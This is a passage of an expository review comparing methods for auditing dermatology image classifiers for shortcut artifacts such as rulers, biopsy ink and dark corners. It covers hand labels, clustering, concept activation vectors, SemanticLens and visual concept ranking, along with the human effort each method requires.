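The first premise, that an audit measures only what is on its list, has an exception, because an auditor can remove everything outside the lesion at once, listed or not. When Bissoto and colleagues replaced the background but left the lesion visible, the AUC of another network fell from 86.3 to 81.5 on ISIC images, and from 83.5 to 77.1 on the Atlas. But this measures only the combined effect of everything removed. The 4.8 points lost on ISIC images may have come from rulers, from differences between cameras or from informative skin around the lesion, so a clinic wouldn't know what to change. Hair and rulers that lie across the lesion also remain in the image.

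The second premise is open to doubt, because the familiar artifacts might explain everything if a network adds up several weak signals from them. Bissoto and colleagues accept this possibility but think it more likely that the real causes are hard to find. A result from Reimers and colleagues supports their view. Images from the same source have neighbouring numbers in the ISIC archive, and the ensemble's scores for melanoma and for moles depended on an image's number even among images with the same diagnosis. Something that differs between sources was therefore probably affecting the scores. It could be a camera's colour cast or a real difference between the lesions.

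Lists can also omit artifacts that researchers already know about. The masks that Wegley and colleagues published for the ISIC 2019 images don't cover coloured patches, the best-tested shortcut. The masks weren't meant to catalogue every shortcut, but someone who used them as an audit list would have missed the patches.

The third premise is true only in a narrow sense. Clustering works without a list of shortcuts, but somebody has to choose the layer, the distance and the plot, and Delzer and Bender found that these choices affect what can appear. Nobody has shown that clustering works equally well when its users have no expectations about what they will find.

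The fourth premise is the weakest. If Bissoto and colleagues are right, some of the most important unlisted features are differences in equipment that people can't see. Clustering would be most valuable for these features, but a person looking at such a cluster would see only ordinary moles. As a partial remedy, an auditor who has records of the clinic, camera and patient could compare them with the cluster, and might find that nearly all its images came from one device. This would show where the images came from, but not what the network detects in them.

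Clustering can add artifacts to a list if they are visible and common enough to form a group. It is much less clear that clustering can find the subtle differences that make lists incomplete.

### Between a list and no list

Some methods combine naming and searching. In *Towards Trustable Skin Cancer Diagnosis via Rewriting Model's Decision* (Yan, Yu and colleagues, 2023), a person names the clusters after they are found and discards any that represent nothing in particular. Like GEBI, the method joins each heatmap to its photograph, but it uses Grad-CAM heatmaps and first applies a Fourier transform, which describes a map by its coarse and fine patterns.

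| Images | Artifacts that Yan and colleagues found |
|---|---|
| ISIC 2016 | Dark corners, dark borders |
| ISIC 2017 | Dark corners, dark borders, hair |
| ISIC 2019 and 2020 combined | Dark corners, dark borders, hair, rulers, air bubbles |
| SynthDerm (artificial images) | Surgical markings |

SynthDerm has surgical markings on melanomas only, so that result confirms that the method can find a planted artifact. Coloured patches appear nowhere in the table. Their absence is unsurprising for the combined set, which includes only the melanomas from 2019, because patches accompany benign moles. It is more worrying for the 2017 set, because Reimers and colleagues report that this set contains patches. Clustering may have missed them, unless they were too few or the network made little use of them.

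Yan and colleagues then trained a CAV for each named artifact, using 70 images with it and 70 without, and replaced the network's final layers with ones that work from concept scores. A person can instruct these layers to ignore a concept. To test this, they built training sets in which every image of one diagnosis had the same artifact. When all the training melanomas had dark corners, the ordinary network recognised only 23.5% of test melanomas. With the new layers instructed to ignore dark corners, the network recognised 85.0%. The benefit varied a lot between artifacts. For air bubbles, the figure rose only from 55.8% to 60%. These experiments test how well the method corrects an artifact that somebody has already named, so they don't measure how many artifacts the clustering overlooks.

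SemanticLens, from Dreyer, Berend and colleagues (2025), in *Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens*, uses a list to reduce the amount of searching. For each channel, it collects the image fragments that activate the channel most. A second model, trained to match skin images with text, converts the fragments into a vector θ, and converts phrases such as "blue-white veil" or "ruler" into vectors of the same kind. An auditor writes one list of valid concepts and one of spurious concepts. The channel's score for each list is its best match:

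*a* = max over *c* of [*s*(*c*, θ) − *s*(∅, θ)]

Here *c* runs over the concepts on the list, *s* is cosine similarity and ∅ is an empty phrase. Channels that match neither list count as unexpected, and a person looks at their fragments. For the ImageNet class "ox", these included channels for palm trees, watermarks and Indian people, all of which often appear in pictures of oxen.

Dreyer and colleagues also audited a VGG16 melanoma classifier, using valid concepts based on the ABCDE rule and spurious concepts from earlier papers. They found channels for rulers, blue patches and reddened skin. The patch and red-skin channels strongly supported the answer "not melanoma". All three artifacts were already on the list, but the audit located them inside the network.

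Dreyer and colleagues deleted 40 suspect channels out of the 512 in the layer before the output, but adding a red tint to the images still lowered accuracy on non-melanomas by more than 20%. The sensitivity fell greatly only when they retrained the network with the affected images removed and artifacts pasted at random onto others. The network probably also carried information about the spurious concepts in channels that matched them less clearly, which suggests that labelling channels one by one gives an incomplete account.

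Another approach is to make the list so long that nobody has to suspect anything on it. Janizek, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models*, tested up to 20,000 common English words, plus dermatological terms. They studied models that take images and text and reply in text, and used ordinary clinical photographs rather than dermoscopic ones. A separate model scores how well each word fits each photograph. Linear regression then finds the direction *v* in the studied model's activations that best predicts those scores. The importance of word *k* is the average change in the log-probability *S* of the answer "malignant" along that direction:

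ψₖ = (1/*N*) Σᵢ ∇*S*(*a*ᵢ) · *v*ₖ

With 20,000 words, some would look important by chance, so the method divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of words. Testing 20,000 words took only about eight seconds more than testing 500.

Two of the highest-ranking words were "tattoo" and "purpura" (bleeding under the skin), but the photographs that best matched them showed the blue or purple ink that dermatologists use to mark lesions for biopsy, not tattoos or purpura. The ranking also led to the prediction that ink should raise the probability of "malignant" on dark skin in every case, but on light skin only when the prompt contains no example photographs with diagnoses.

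Janizek and colleagues tested this by drawing four purple dots at random positions on computer-generated images of lesion-free skin. The results matched the prediction, which is good evidence because the prediction included a case in which the dots should have no effect. However, the experiment compared purple dots only with no dots, so other conspicuous marks might also have had an effect, as the red circles did in the GEBI study.

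Visual concept ranking has an advantage for a hospital that audits a model with its own images, where a feature may accompany a different label than it did in training. In one set of experiments, a feature accompanied the negative label in training and the positive label in the audit images. Visual concept ranking identified the direction of the feature's effect in 92% of cases, compared with 18% for a method that only correlated the feature with the model's answers. But it failed for features defined by position, such as left and right, which heatmaps show well. Someone also has to check the images behind each word; otherwise, the audit would wrongly report "tattoo" as a finding about tattoos.

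### How a cluster becomes a list entry

Clustering may bring together only some of the images that contain an artifact. Pahde and colleagues use those images to find the rest. In their 2025 procedure, an analyst labels the clustered images as containing the artifact, treats all others as free of it for now, and trains a CAV *h* to separate the two sets. Every image *x* then gets a score from its activations *a*(*x*):

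*s* = *h* · *a*(*x*)

An analyst looks through the highest-scoring images that don't yet have the label, adds it where it belongs, and retrains the CAV, repeating this until the labels stop changing. At the start, images that are missing the label are wrongly used as negative examples, which makes the CAV less accurate, so each correction should improve the next ranking.

At ten seconds per image, a person would need about seventy hours to check all of ISIC 2019. If a good ranking put most of the inked images among the first 1,000, they could find those in about three hours.

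Pahde and colleagues tested the ranking on unseen images from three medical collections, including ISIC 2019, using VGG16 and ResNet50 networks. CAVs generally ranked the images better than the best single channel did, but the results depended heavily on the layer. For pacemakers in chest X-rays, CAVs worked in the later layers and failed in the earlier ones. The researchers used CAVs from linear classifiers for this test because these predict the presence of an artifact better than Pattern-CAVs do.

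The most useful result concerned rulers. Pahde and colleagues looked at the top 1% of scores among ISIC images labeled as having no ruler. The examples they show from this group do contain rulers, which the earlier annotators had missed. The ranking therefore improved a hand-made list, and measuring its accuracy against the old labels counts some correct answers as mistakes. It is unclear how many rulers the ranking itself missed. Images that look unlike the original cluster, such as those with an unusual type of ruler, could get low scores, so the person checking would never see them.

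Once the images have labels, the auditor can do everything that a list allows, such as calculating error rates and running dependence tests. The CAV can also help cut out the artifact to make a poisoned test set.

### How much work people have to do

Each approach needs people at a different stage:

| Approach | Before the analysis | Afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Hand labels (Bissoto and colleagues) | About 24,000 judgements | Calculate correlations and build trap sets |
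| Dependence tests (Reimers and colleagues) | Define and measure each feature | Decide what a positive result means |
| Clustering | None | Choose plots, read clusters in each class |
| Clustering with CAVs (Yan and colleagues) | None | Name clusters, collect 140 images per artifact |
| SemanticLens | Write lists of valid and spurious concepts | Inspect the unmatched channels |
| Visual concept ranking | Choose a vocabulary | Check the pictures behind the top words |
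| Ranking by CAV (Pahde and colleagues) | Find a few examples | Check the top images in each round |

Exact outlines take the most labour. Wegley and colleagues reviewed the whole ISIC 2019 set for ink and dark corners and drew the masks for both by hand. For hair and rulers, software drew the first masks and people corrected them. Three reviewers then rechecked the ink and two rechecked the dark corners.

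Reading clusters takes fewer hours, but more of them need an expert, since a student can learn to spot a ruler but may not recognise a sign of disease. Clusters are also specific to one network, so somebody has to read them again after retraining, whereas a label such as "contains a ruler" describes the photograph and remains valid for every classifier tested on it.
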